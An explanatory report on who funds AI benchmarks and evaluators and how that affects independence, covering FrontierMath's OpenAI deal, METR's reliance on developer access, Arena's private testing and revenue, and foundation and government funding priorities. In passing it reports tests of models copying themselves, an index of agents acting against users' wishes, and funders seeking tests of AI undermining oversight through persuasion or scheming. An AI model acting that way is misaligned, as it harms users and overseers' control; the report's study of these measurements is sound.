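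Even under a ban on training, a developer can use a benchmark to guide its work on a model. With the problems and solutions in-house, OpenAI could test many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. If Epoch alone held the problems, OpenAI would learn only how well a finished model did. OpenAI staff denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The denial is more plausible because mathematicians had started writing the problems only a few months before the o3 announcement.

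Epoch's first reply also made the private holdout sound more reassuring than it was. Besiroglu described it as a safeguard that allowed independent checks, but around the same time Epoch's lead mathematician said his team was still developing it. The mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model itself.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has largely changed its practice. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch often states in its posts about new results how many problems OpenAI can see.

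Epoch has also changed who owns its newer work. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns Open Problems, and anyone can buy access to the programs that check proposed solutions. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. The problems are unsolved, so there is no answer key to leak, but a buyer can privately check as many attempts as it likes. Selling access on equal terms is fairer to other developers than the original deal, though it still favours those willing to pay.

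### Did access raise OpenAI's scores?

In April 2025, Epoch published its own test of o3, which scored lower than OpenAI had announced. The difference does not prove that OpenAI misused the problems, because developers can also get higher scores by giving a model more computing power, using a different scaffold or testing another version.

A more useful check is to compare how OpenAI's models score on problems whose solutions the company has and on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. If the models had learned from the solutions, they should do better on the first group. Epoch reported such comparisons for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

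| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI has the solution | Solved when Epoch withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, at least once in two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the withheld problems, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. The withheld problems may be easier. The three results are also weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because successive models tend to solve the same problems. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that at least one earlier model had solved.

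On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 percentage points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions were withheld. Epoch found that this difference was not statistically significant, but with only 53 solutions withheld, the margin of error is about 15 points. The results are consistent with either no advantage or a fairly large one. The comparison also tests only the effect of having the solutions, because OpenAI has the statements of all the Tiers 1–3 problems and could have worked on them itself.

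Epoch made these comparisons before it corrected the benchmark in June 2026. On Tier 4 it repaired 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so errors may have affected the two groups differently. If OpenAI's models often gave the same wrong answers as the old key, but only on problems for which the company had that key, that pattern would be strong evidence that the models had learned from it.

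OpenAI's contract affected what Epoch told the public, and this lasted through the benchmark's launch. The evidence so far doesn't establish that access inflated OpenAI's scores.

### Can free access create dependence?

METR avoids the problems of a paid contract by accepting no money from AI companies. It has also tightened its rules on private donations. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from AI lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. According to its About page, it now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This matters because employees often own shares in the company they work for.

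METR still depends on developers for access to models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the earlier appeal, METR listed free model access among its conflicting incentives.

METR doesn't put a total value on the tokens, but at list prices, as calculated earlier, 14 people who each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher would use up METR's whole annual budget. If developers stopped providing this much free AI, an evaluator that relied on it would have to raise a lot of money or cut its research.

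Evaluators could pay for ordinary model use themselves, but they can get early or special access only if the developer agrees. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and answers to questions about OpenAI's practices. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public post.

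METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account. The requirement put METR under pressure, since a company's communications team has reasons to object to bad news as well as to leaked secrets. Showing that it also biased METR's conclusions would require further evidence, such as an earlier draft that was less favourable before OpenAI changed it.

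An evaluator could avoid such conditions by testing only models that anyone can use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, of which 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, which are free to download. Refusing partnerships would therefore have made METR's work less dependent on developers but much narrower, especially in its coverage of unreleased models.

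To get access, evaluators must also keep sensitive information confidential internally. METR (2026) sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality, which can cover unreleased models, its relationships with AI labs, and its funding. Without such protections, companies would share less. But the more of a relationship an evaluator keeps secret, the harder it is for outsiders to judge whether it is independent.

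Developers depend on evaluators too. A company that cut METR off after a critical report would lose an outside assessment that customers and officials take seriously, and could draw more attention to the criticism. METR also works with several companies, so no single company can cut off all its access. Open retaliation would therefore probably be rare, but these constraints do less to stop a company from responding a little later each time or offering its next early test to a friendlier group.

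### What would independent payment look like?

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several evaluation organisations. They want each evaluator to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest. Four of their conditions concern money:

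- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
- Its funding should be secure enough to continue if it uses reasonable methods and reaches unflattering conclusions.

These conditions would still allow a company to pay a fixed fee for the evaluation, but that can put pressure on an evaluator when there is a chance of more work. Suppose each contract pays $100,000 and the customer renews with a probability of 80% each time. The evaluator can then expect four further contracts. If a harsh report permanently lowers the probability to 50%, the evaluator can expect only one. The report costs the evaluator $300,000 in expected fees, even though the payment for the current work doesn't change.

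Secure funding is meant to deal with this problem, but the letter doesn't say who would provide it. An evaluator could use reserves or a foundation grant. It would also have less incentive to please the developer if someone else chose the evaluator.

It is also unclear what counts as "significant" business. Epoch has sold OpenAI both benchmark work and access to verifiers. If Epoch staff worked inside OpenAI as evaluators, those sales might break the rule, depending on their share of Epoch's total income. Outsiders could check compliance if the limit were set as a share of income and the amounts were published.

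The signatories want companies to have less control over publication than METR accepted in June for GPT-5.6 Sol. They would let a company request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, so it could not block a passage for being embarrassing. The letter doesn't bind any company, but its signatories want such conditions standardised and enforced.

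### Do shared donors undermine independence?

An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still belong to the same small network of people as the companies it tests. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this objection to the Forum, which has twelve member organisations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help set up evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been interested in the risks of AI.

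One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation that works on AI standards. Hedley previously worked at OpenAI as a policy and ethics adviser and at Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the same movement. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its donors. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. Evaluators also hire one another. Epoch lists a software engineering benchmark for METR among its work in 2025.

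Bak-Coleman accepts that these people may have good intentions and may have sold any shares they held in AI companies. He is concerned about the structure and whether the public can trust it. Using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, he asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same connections between oil companies, a charity and its environmental inspectors.

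The evaluators' best reply is that their policies deal with the most direct conflicts. METR refuses company payments and employee donations, requires a written description of possible staff conflicts, and promises to disclose any it cannot remove. Epoch seeks full editorial independence in its partnerships and publishes a list of major donors. Former employees of AI companies also bring knowledge that an evaluator needs. Someone who has never worked on AI systems may not know which questions to ask or notice when a company's answer leaves something out.

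A company usually wants people to hear that its model is safe, while a foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe may be more interested in signs of danger. Shared donors could therefore make evaluators too alarmed rather than too lenient. If a donor has also invested in an AI company, its two interests may conflict, and the connection alone doesn't show which is stronger.

But the policies handle one person's conflict of interest better than an outlook that a whole field shares. An evaluator can take a staff member who owns OpenAI shares off an assessment of OpenAI, but it can't do the same with its main source of donations or with beliefs that nearly all its staff and donors hold. METR also applies the reasonable-outsider test to itself, though an outside panel could do so more credibly. Bak-Coleman has therefore identified a real problem of appearance and a plausible source of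 shared error, but he hasn't shown that a donor changed an evaluator's findings.

### How far does the comparison with medicine hold?

Medicine has better evidence on whether sponsors affect results. Bak-Coleman links to a review by Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. The review found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reported favourable results and conclusions more often than studies with other funding. This pattern does not prove that any particular sponsored study is wrong. Part of the difference could arise if companies mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to do well.

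A sponsor of AI tests can influence results in some of the same ways as a sponsor of drug trials. A drug company can compare its product with a weak alternative, and an AI developer can similarly choose a scaffold that suits its own model. Companies in both fields may also be able to withhold disappointing results.

But other people can often check an AI result much faster than a medical one. Epoch published its own o3 scores about four months after OpenAI's announcement, while repeating a large drug trial can take years. A sponsor's competitor can also score highest on the benchmark. Google's Deep Think set records on FrontierMath even though OpenAI had paid for the problems and had most of the solutions. Checks by other people are much weaker when the test items are secret or the model is unreleased, because outsiders cannot repeat the test.

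The medical findings are about companies that pay for research on their own products, so they are most relevant to developers' contracts with evaluators, less relevant to free use of models, and least relevant to funding from foundations that don't sell AI. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers would need many tests of the same models by evaluators with different sources of funding. They would also need a record of unpublished tests that developers paid for.

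## Can benchmarks earn their own revenue?

A benchmark's makers can earn money without charging anyone to see the scores. The best example is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, which publishes free rankings of AI models based on users' votes. By June 2026, its annualized sales had reached $100 million. Customers pay for things the public rankings don't include, such as early results for unreleased models.

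| What the company sells | Main buyers | What has to stay private | Incentive for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test results | AI developers | Scores of unreleased models | Allow more private tests and keep repeat customers happy |
| Detailed data, such as votes and failed answers | AI developers | Most of the data | Collect what is useful for training, even if it makes the ranking easier to climb |
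| Subscriptions | Companies choosing a model, investors | The detailed analysis | Cover commercially popular subjects and hold back the most useful findings |
| Custom tests | Companies with a particular use in mind | The customer's tasks and results | Move staff from public to private work |
| Expert-written training data | AI developers | The data itself | Publish tests that reveal weaknesses the data could fix |
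| Another product, which the benchmark advertises | That product's customers | Nothing | Choose subjects that suit the product, and lose interest once the publicity fades |

Some of these products compete with the benchmark for the same material. A company can keep an expert's question for a private holdout or sell it to developers as training data, but doing both would contaminate the holdout. A developer might pay for the question straight away, while keeping it in the holdout earns nothing directly.

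### How does Arena make money?

A visitor to Arena's website types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 20 points should win about 53%.

Arena's users write the questions and judge the answers in return for free use of the models. They had cast 82 million votes by June 2026, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Arena therefore pays nothing for questions and judgments, the two largest costs of an expert-written benchmark.

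Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. Early on, it admitted that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model". In September 2025 it launched a paid service, which it described as detailed evaluations based on users' feedback, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models. Arena also ranks these companies' models.

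The service reached $30 million in annualised revenue by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so Arena had not yet earned $100 million. If sales grew steadily between those dates, it had taken in roughly $35 million to $40 million. Customers pay based on usage, so Arena's income could drop quickly if developers tested fewer models.

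Investors have put far more than that into Arena. Reuters reported a $150 million round in January 2026 that valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October, investors added $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's total funding is now about $450 million. The latest valuation is around 31 times annualised revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep growing fast.

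Offering free voting does not guarantee a viable business. Yupp, a similar service, raised $33 million and shut down in March 2026. Design Arena, a smaller rival with about 10 employees, had 5.3 million users in August, but Sacra reports that a few large customers provide most of its revenue. Developers pay it for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and results timed for a model's launch.

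### Did private testing distort Arena's ranking?

Private testing at Arena was controversial before the paid service existed. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 contests from the live site from January to March 2025, which let them count unreleased models that developers were testing under codenames.

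Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic groups. Arena published a score only for the version a developer released, so developers could test many versions and release the one that scored best.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. To show how much luck can matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

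Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the highest score benefits from that noise.

Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. The researchers had also run a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

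The gain also shrinks after release, as new votes dilute the lucky early votes. If a model starts with 2,000 votes that overstate its score by 20 points, the overstatement falls to about 10 points after 2,000 accurate votes and to about 2 after 18,000. But developers often cite Arena's rankings when they launch a model, which is when the overstatement is largest.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the data that users create. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said open models received 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

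Access to Arena's data could be valuable. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this result is weak evidence about live votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. But in October 2026, Arena reported that training on 5 million of its votes had lifted an image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its live image ranking. The training may have made the images better, since people preferred them. The result also shows that a developer with enough of Arena's data can use it to climb Arena's ranking.

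Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that large developers tested more because they built more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere has a stake in the dispute because Arena ranks its models and eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere. The study also included some of Cohere's private tests.

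Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena had skipped the question of selective publication in its first response. Arena did promise that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the resulting score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. In the example above, half the overstatement would remain when Arena removed the label, and a developer who tested 10 versions would avoid the label.

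Arena has since tightened other rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The rule addresses a problem from the launch of Llama 4, when Meta had entered a version tuned for Arena.

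Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every private score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Such a limit would now cost Arena money, because its customers pay by use. Their study covers the period before the paid service began, so it can't show whether payment has affected the rankings. LMArena promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. Outsiders could check this more easily if Arena published how many private tests each customer bought and how that customer's released models ranked.

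### Subscriptions at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index for free and sells custom tests and subscriptions to more detailed research. Unlike Arena, it has to pay for much of its testing, because it must run each new model on the index's fixed tasks.

For example, 100 runs a year at $15,000 each, roughly the minimum for Claude Fable 5.2, would cost $1.5 million. Thirty subscribers paying $50,000 each would cover this, but not staff costs. Many models cost much less to run than Fable 5.2, so such a business doesn't need as much revenue as Arena to keep a public index up to date.

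Subscriptions also give the seller more reason to be accurate when the subscribers are companies choosing a model. Those companies lose money if a ranking misleads them, whereas a developer may be happy with a flattering one. But AI developers are also natural buyers of custom tests, so the seller's independence depends partly on how much of its revenue comes from them. The same is true of nonprofit evaluators that accept contracts from developers.

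### Ranking models and selling the data to improve them

Scale AI, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, sells human-made training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes one of these rankings, SEAL Showdown, which compares models for users of different regions, professions and ages. Its voters, like Arena's, are unpaid volunteers who get free access to leading models.

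The data business is much larger than the evaluation business. Sacra puts Scale's annualised revenue at $1.5 billion and that of Mercor, another data company, at $2 billion in June 2026, or 20 times Arena's. If a company like Scale spent $5 million a year on public benchmarks, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue, comparable to a modest advertising budget. A data company can therefore keep funding a benchmark that has no customers of its own, as long as managers think it helps to sell data.

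This arrangement gives the company a reason to publish hard tests, because a low score suggests that a developer needs more training data. Hard tests are also useful to the public, but the company may choose to test weaknesses it can sell data to fix and neglect others. If the same experts write the test and the training data, the company's customers may also do better on the test than equally good models from other developers, even if no customer has seen the questions. Scale also has a conflict of interest because Meta, which develops its own models, invested in it in June 2025 at an implied valuation of $29 billion.

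Data companies also have commercial reasons to criticise Arena, whose chief executive says it competes with them "for the same dollar". Surge AI, one of these companies, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that voters prefer answers that look impressive to correct ones, and gave examples of winning answers that contained false statements. But two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time, and careful judges may do little better when the answers are nearly equal. The 52% would be more informative if independent experts had judged the same answers without knowing how users had voted.

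### What does Snorkel gain from free benchmarks?

Snorkel AI, a company that develops data for AI systems, pays for benchmarks that other people make. In February 2026, Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026) announced $3 million for Open Benchmarks Grants. Selected teams get some combination of money, help from Snorkel in producing expert data, and joint work with its researchers and engineers. Six partners contribute research, advice and credits for their platforms:

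- Hugging Face
- Prime Intellect
- Together AI
- Factory HQ
- Harbor
- PyTorch.

Applications opened in March, and Snorkel makes selections every quarter. The company wants tests with more realistic working environments, longer tasks and more complex results, such as a whole software product instead of a single answer. The $3 million would cover about five grants the size of the one Carnegie Mellon received for TheAgentCompany. Snorkel didn't say in the announcement how much of the $3 million is cash, so the teams may have less than that to spend on their own staff.

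Snorkel AI argues that the best open benchmarks set new directions for AI development. If so, they also create demand for training data in those areas, and a company that helped build the tests would learn early what developers need. Snorkel also gains publicity and contacts with researchers, while its partners introduce their platforms to potential customers. These benefits don't require Snorkel to own the benchmarks or hide the questions, so the public gets more from this arrangement than from most of the products in the table. But Snorkel, like other funders, has less to gain from paying to repair a benchmark than from launching one.

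### Do sales pay for maintenance?

Arena is the best evidence that a benchmark business can keep its public work going. In 2026 it added rankings for AI agents and factual accuracy, published the full history of its leaderboards, and released an index of how often agents act against users' wishes, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. But Arena has raised about $450 million from investors, so it could have done all this without making a profit. If investors stop adding money, it will have to rely more on sales to fund this work.

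Arena is also unusually easy to keep fresh, because users supply new questions every day. There is little sign that sales can cover repairs to benchmarks with fixed, expert-written questions. For example, Epoch AI's verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems had only one buyer by July 2026. A benchmark that relies on one customer could lose its maintenance budget if that customer switches to another test.

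A benchmark is most likely to find customers when its results help someone with money make a better product or purchase. Many useful benchmarks don't meet this condition:

- **Tests of harm to outsiders.** A developer may not want to pay for evidence that its model produces hate speech about people who aren't its customers.
- **Tests for people with little money.** Speakers of a small language or patients in a poor country may need a reliable chatbot, but they can't offer a testing company much revenue.
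- **Tests for a small research field.** The scientists who compare neural networks on The Well's physics simulations benefit from the benchmark, but often depend on grants themselves.
- **Old benchmarks kept for comparison.** Historians and forecasters need consistent scores over many years, while developers have little use for a test that their models have already saturated.

Governments may buy some of these, as they have already bought tests for biological weapons risks. Discounts can also help a little. LMArena, for example, promised flexible prices for nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. But a discount on an existing service doesn't pay anyone to build and maintain a test for a language that no large customer asks about.

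## Do funders decide which abilities and risks get measured?

Funders influence which subjects get benchmarks, but so do researchers, AI developers and practical problems such as grading. In the grants it has published from its 2023 call for agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy gave almost three times as much to cybersecurity as to software, office and data work. It may have steered researchers towards cybersecurity, or researchers in that field may have sent it better proposals.

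### How can a funder influence the choice of subject?

Funders influence what gets measured most visibly through the wording of their calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call refused tests of fairness and values, and it also excluded some other projects by requiring every benchmark to test an agent. Coefficient Giving therefore lists LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning questions, as an example of what it would not fund. To qualify, a test of legal work would have needed something like a simulated law office, which takes far more software to build.

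The examples in a call may also influence what gets measured. This call mentioned a test, proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, that requires an AI system to make a million dollars. Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* records a grant of $54,270 in June 2024 for a benchmark of how well agents make money on their own. Harmony Intelligence may already have had the idea, but the example showed applicants that the foundation would take it seriously.

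A funder also chooses among the applicants. Outsiders can rarely tell whether those choices favour a subject, because most funders publish their awards but not their rejections. If cybersecurity got 40% of the money, for example, the funder favoured it if it made up 20% of equally good proposals, but disfavoured it if it made up 60%.

Because budgets are limited, what gets measured depends partly on how much it costs to measure. A program can grade many hacking tasks by checking whether the agent found a hidden piece of text. But if two clinicians each spent 15 minutes grading every conversation in a 1,000-conversation mental health test, at $100 an hour each, grading would cost $50,000 for one model and $500,000 for ten. Experiments that follow people for months can cost even more. Open Philanthropy left such experiments to its much smaller companion call for proposals.

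Finally, researchers guess what funders want before they write a proposal. A group that expects no money for fairness tests may never apply, and its decision leaves no record. Some funders also try to influence the work of researchers they don't fund. The AI Security Institute says it publishes its research agenda partly to "motivate support and funding across this research field". Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone interested in the subject to read its 2025 call because it contained research questions the foundation considered important for the field.

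### Who has paid to measure what?

The table counts known cases and is not a census. A case is a grant, a contract, a paid test or a continuing programme.

| Subject | Foundations and individual donors | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, office and research work | 13: Open Philanthropy (12), Schmidt Sciences | 1: Britain's AI Security Institute | 4: OpenAI (3), Snorkel AI |
| Mathematics | 3: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Nat Friedman | 0 | 3: OpenAI, Google (2) |
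| Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | 6: Open Philanthropy | 4: Britain's institute, EU (2), US testing centre | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1: the Audacious Project's gift to METR | 2: Britain's institute, EU | 0 |
| Mental health | 0 | 0 | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Social harms, such as unfairness and manipulation | 1: Survival and Flourishing Fund | 3: Britain's institute, EU (2) | 0 |
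| Languages other than English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasting and making money | 2: Open Philanthropy | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out both general tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and the tests developers run on their own models before release. The zeros for companies therefore don't mean companies ignore those risks. Open Philanthropy looks especially prominent because it publishes a page for each grant. Programmes announced in languages other than English are easy to miss.

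Some cases fit more than one row. FutureHouse's LAB-Bench counts as research work, but it could also count under biological weapons because governments have used it to test models before release.

Even with these caveats, different kinds of funder pay to measure different things. Governments mostly pay to measure dangers. Companies have paid for tests of coding and mathematics, where a high score helps to sell a model, and for tests of mental health, where a bad answer could hurt a user and damage the company. Foundations have paid for the widest range of subjects, though one foundation accounts for most of the foundation-funded cases.

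### What changed at Britain's institute?

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also announced a team to research criminal misuse with the Home Office, the country's interior ministry. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

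Fortune (2025) reported that the government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, responded to suggestions of a change by saying it had focused on security from the start. Kyle also said its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If they were right, the new name mostly described what the institute already did. The government's statement could still have discouraged outside researchers from proposing work on bias.

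The AI Security Institute's later work covers more than the examples in Kyle's letter. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has chapters on loss of control and on AI's effects on society. Success rates on simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The institute also looked at people's use of AI for political research and emotional support.

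These chapters are weak evidence of what the institute chose to measure after the change. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report draws on two years of testing, so some of the work came before the new name. The AI Security Institute's own list of research areas is better evidence. It still includes "human influence", meaning how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy, and the resilience of society as critical sectors adopt AI. Bias is not on the list, but the institute presents the list only as examples.

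Security testing has grown. The AI Security Institute reports that it has tested more than 30 models and, in one year, deepened its tests of cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and alignment (whether models behave as intended). In October 2026, it published two posts about biological AI. For one, its researchers tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information.

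The institute therefore kept some social subjects and expanded its work on security. To find out whether the new policy reduced testing for bias, someone would have to count the institute's bias tests before and after February 2025.

### Did Open Philanthropy turn to catastrophic risks?

In its first call for proposals, in 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would help predict whether agents could replace workers in large professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research. In its second call, in 2025, it accepted new benchmarks only if they were relevant to a *global catastrophic risk*, one that could do enormous harm, such as by threatening billions of lives.

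Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* lists four kinds of ability that the foundation particularly wanted to test in 2025:

- automating AI research
- quickly mastering unfamiliar environments that contain opponents
- undermining human oversight, for example through persuasion or scheming
- carrying out cyberattacks.

Applicants could propose another ability if they explained why a particular catastrophe would require it. The foundation also preferred direct tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, to tests of general skills, such as programming. A benchmark of office work like TheAgentCompany would have been unlikely to qualify.

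The earlier awards already leaned the same way. Besides the 15 grants listed earlier in connection with the 2023 call, Open Philanthropy made at least five more. Open Philanthropy supported a cybersecurity benchmark at the University of Maryland, and another grant from Open Philanthropy paid for one at Straumli. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records a follow-up grant for hacking tests in April 2025. The other two were Harmony Intelligence's grant and one that Open Philanthropy made to the Forecasting Research Institute. The 20 grants divide as follows:

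| Subject | Grants | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 6 | $8.2 million | 40% |
| AI research | 5 | $3.9 million | 19% |
| Biology research | 1 | $2.9 million | 14% |
| Software, office and data work | 4 | $2.9 million | 14% |
| Other scientific research | 2 | $2.3 million | 11% |
| Forecasting and making money | 2 | $0.2 million | 1% |

Cybersecurity and AI research received 59% of this money, and both are on the 2025 list. So although the second call's wording was narrower, it would still have covered most of the money awarded.

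No list of awards from the second call has been published, so the foundation's later grants are the best clue to what followed. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a gift of $10 million over three years to the research organisation RAND in September 2025. The gift supports Canary, a project that develops evaluation methods and tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This fits the foundation's new emphasis, though the gift may not have come from the call.

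The foundation has also kept paying for broader measurement. Its October 2026 support for Epoch AI, which tests mathematics and general abilities, was more than twice the size of the RAND gift. In 2026 it opened a funding call on AI, health and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries. It expected to award $10–30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* directs work on catastrophic risks to a separate fund. A test of medical chatbots might qualify as research on AI's risks in poor countries, but the foundation's example projects include work on access to new medicines and on international institutions.

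### Which subjects do benchmarks miss?

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call mentioned professions with a large share of the labour market, but few of its grants were about such jobs. The descriptions of the four grants for software, office and data work mention software engineers, managers, accountants and data scientists. None of the 20 grants funded a benchmark of nursing, teaching or driving. The call didn't rule out physical work. Coefficient Giving even gave the example of an agent that has to order ingredients and hire a human cook to make a meal for four people. But such a test is slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

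Languages other than English are the clearest gap in the table of funders. Tests in other languages exist, including the 15 Arabic sets from which the Jais 3 developers removed errors, but a translated test can still miss problems particular to a country. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) cites studies from India that found caste and religious stereotypes that Western fairness benchmarks capture poorly. She wants countries to be able to design and check tests that reflect their own languages, laws and risks.

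Deshmukh also argues that researchers at elite universities and companies design most benchmarks, with little involvement from social scientists, but she gives no count of benchmarks by institution. Dave and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that offer some evidence that researchers concentrate on a few standard datasets. This can extend a funder's influence, because researchers may keep using a popular dataset long after its grant has ended. It also makes scores easier to compare.

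A foundation can fund a benchmark on an overlooked subject, but developers may ignore it. Deshmukh reports that 63.2% of the benchmarks highlighted in model releases were each used by only one developer. Governments can help by running a benchmark themselves, as British and American officials did with LAB-Bench and Cybench.

### A simulation of funders and benchmarks

Dave and colleagues used a simulation to study how the choice of benchmarks could change what AI companies build. The simulation has six fictional AI developers, 51 groups of users, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet and four types of funder: venture capital firms, corporate investors, governments and foundations. In each of 40 simulated months, the developers divide their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, and the users, regulator and funders respond.

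The funders in the simulation give money to AI developers, not to benchmark makers. Venture capital firms favour small, growing developers and never fund the one open-source developer. Corporate investors favour developers with a large market share. Governments and foundations have the same scoring formula, which favours growing developers with few incidents, so the simulation offers little evidence of how their priorities might differ.

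Benchmarks affect the developers' research through this rule:

research target = 0.8 × what benchmarks seem to reward + 0.2 × what users seem to value

Across the simulation's 13 benchmarks, reasoning makes up about 26% of the scores but only 18% of users' initial needs. Communication makes up 17% of the scores and 27% of those needs. A developer that knew these figures exactly would aim to put about 24% of its research into reasoning and 19% into communication, although its users care more about communication.

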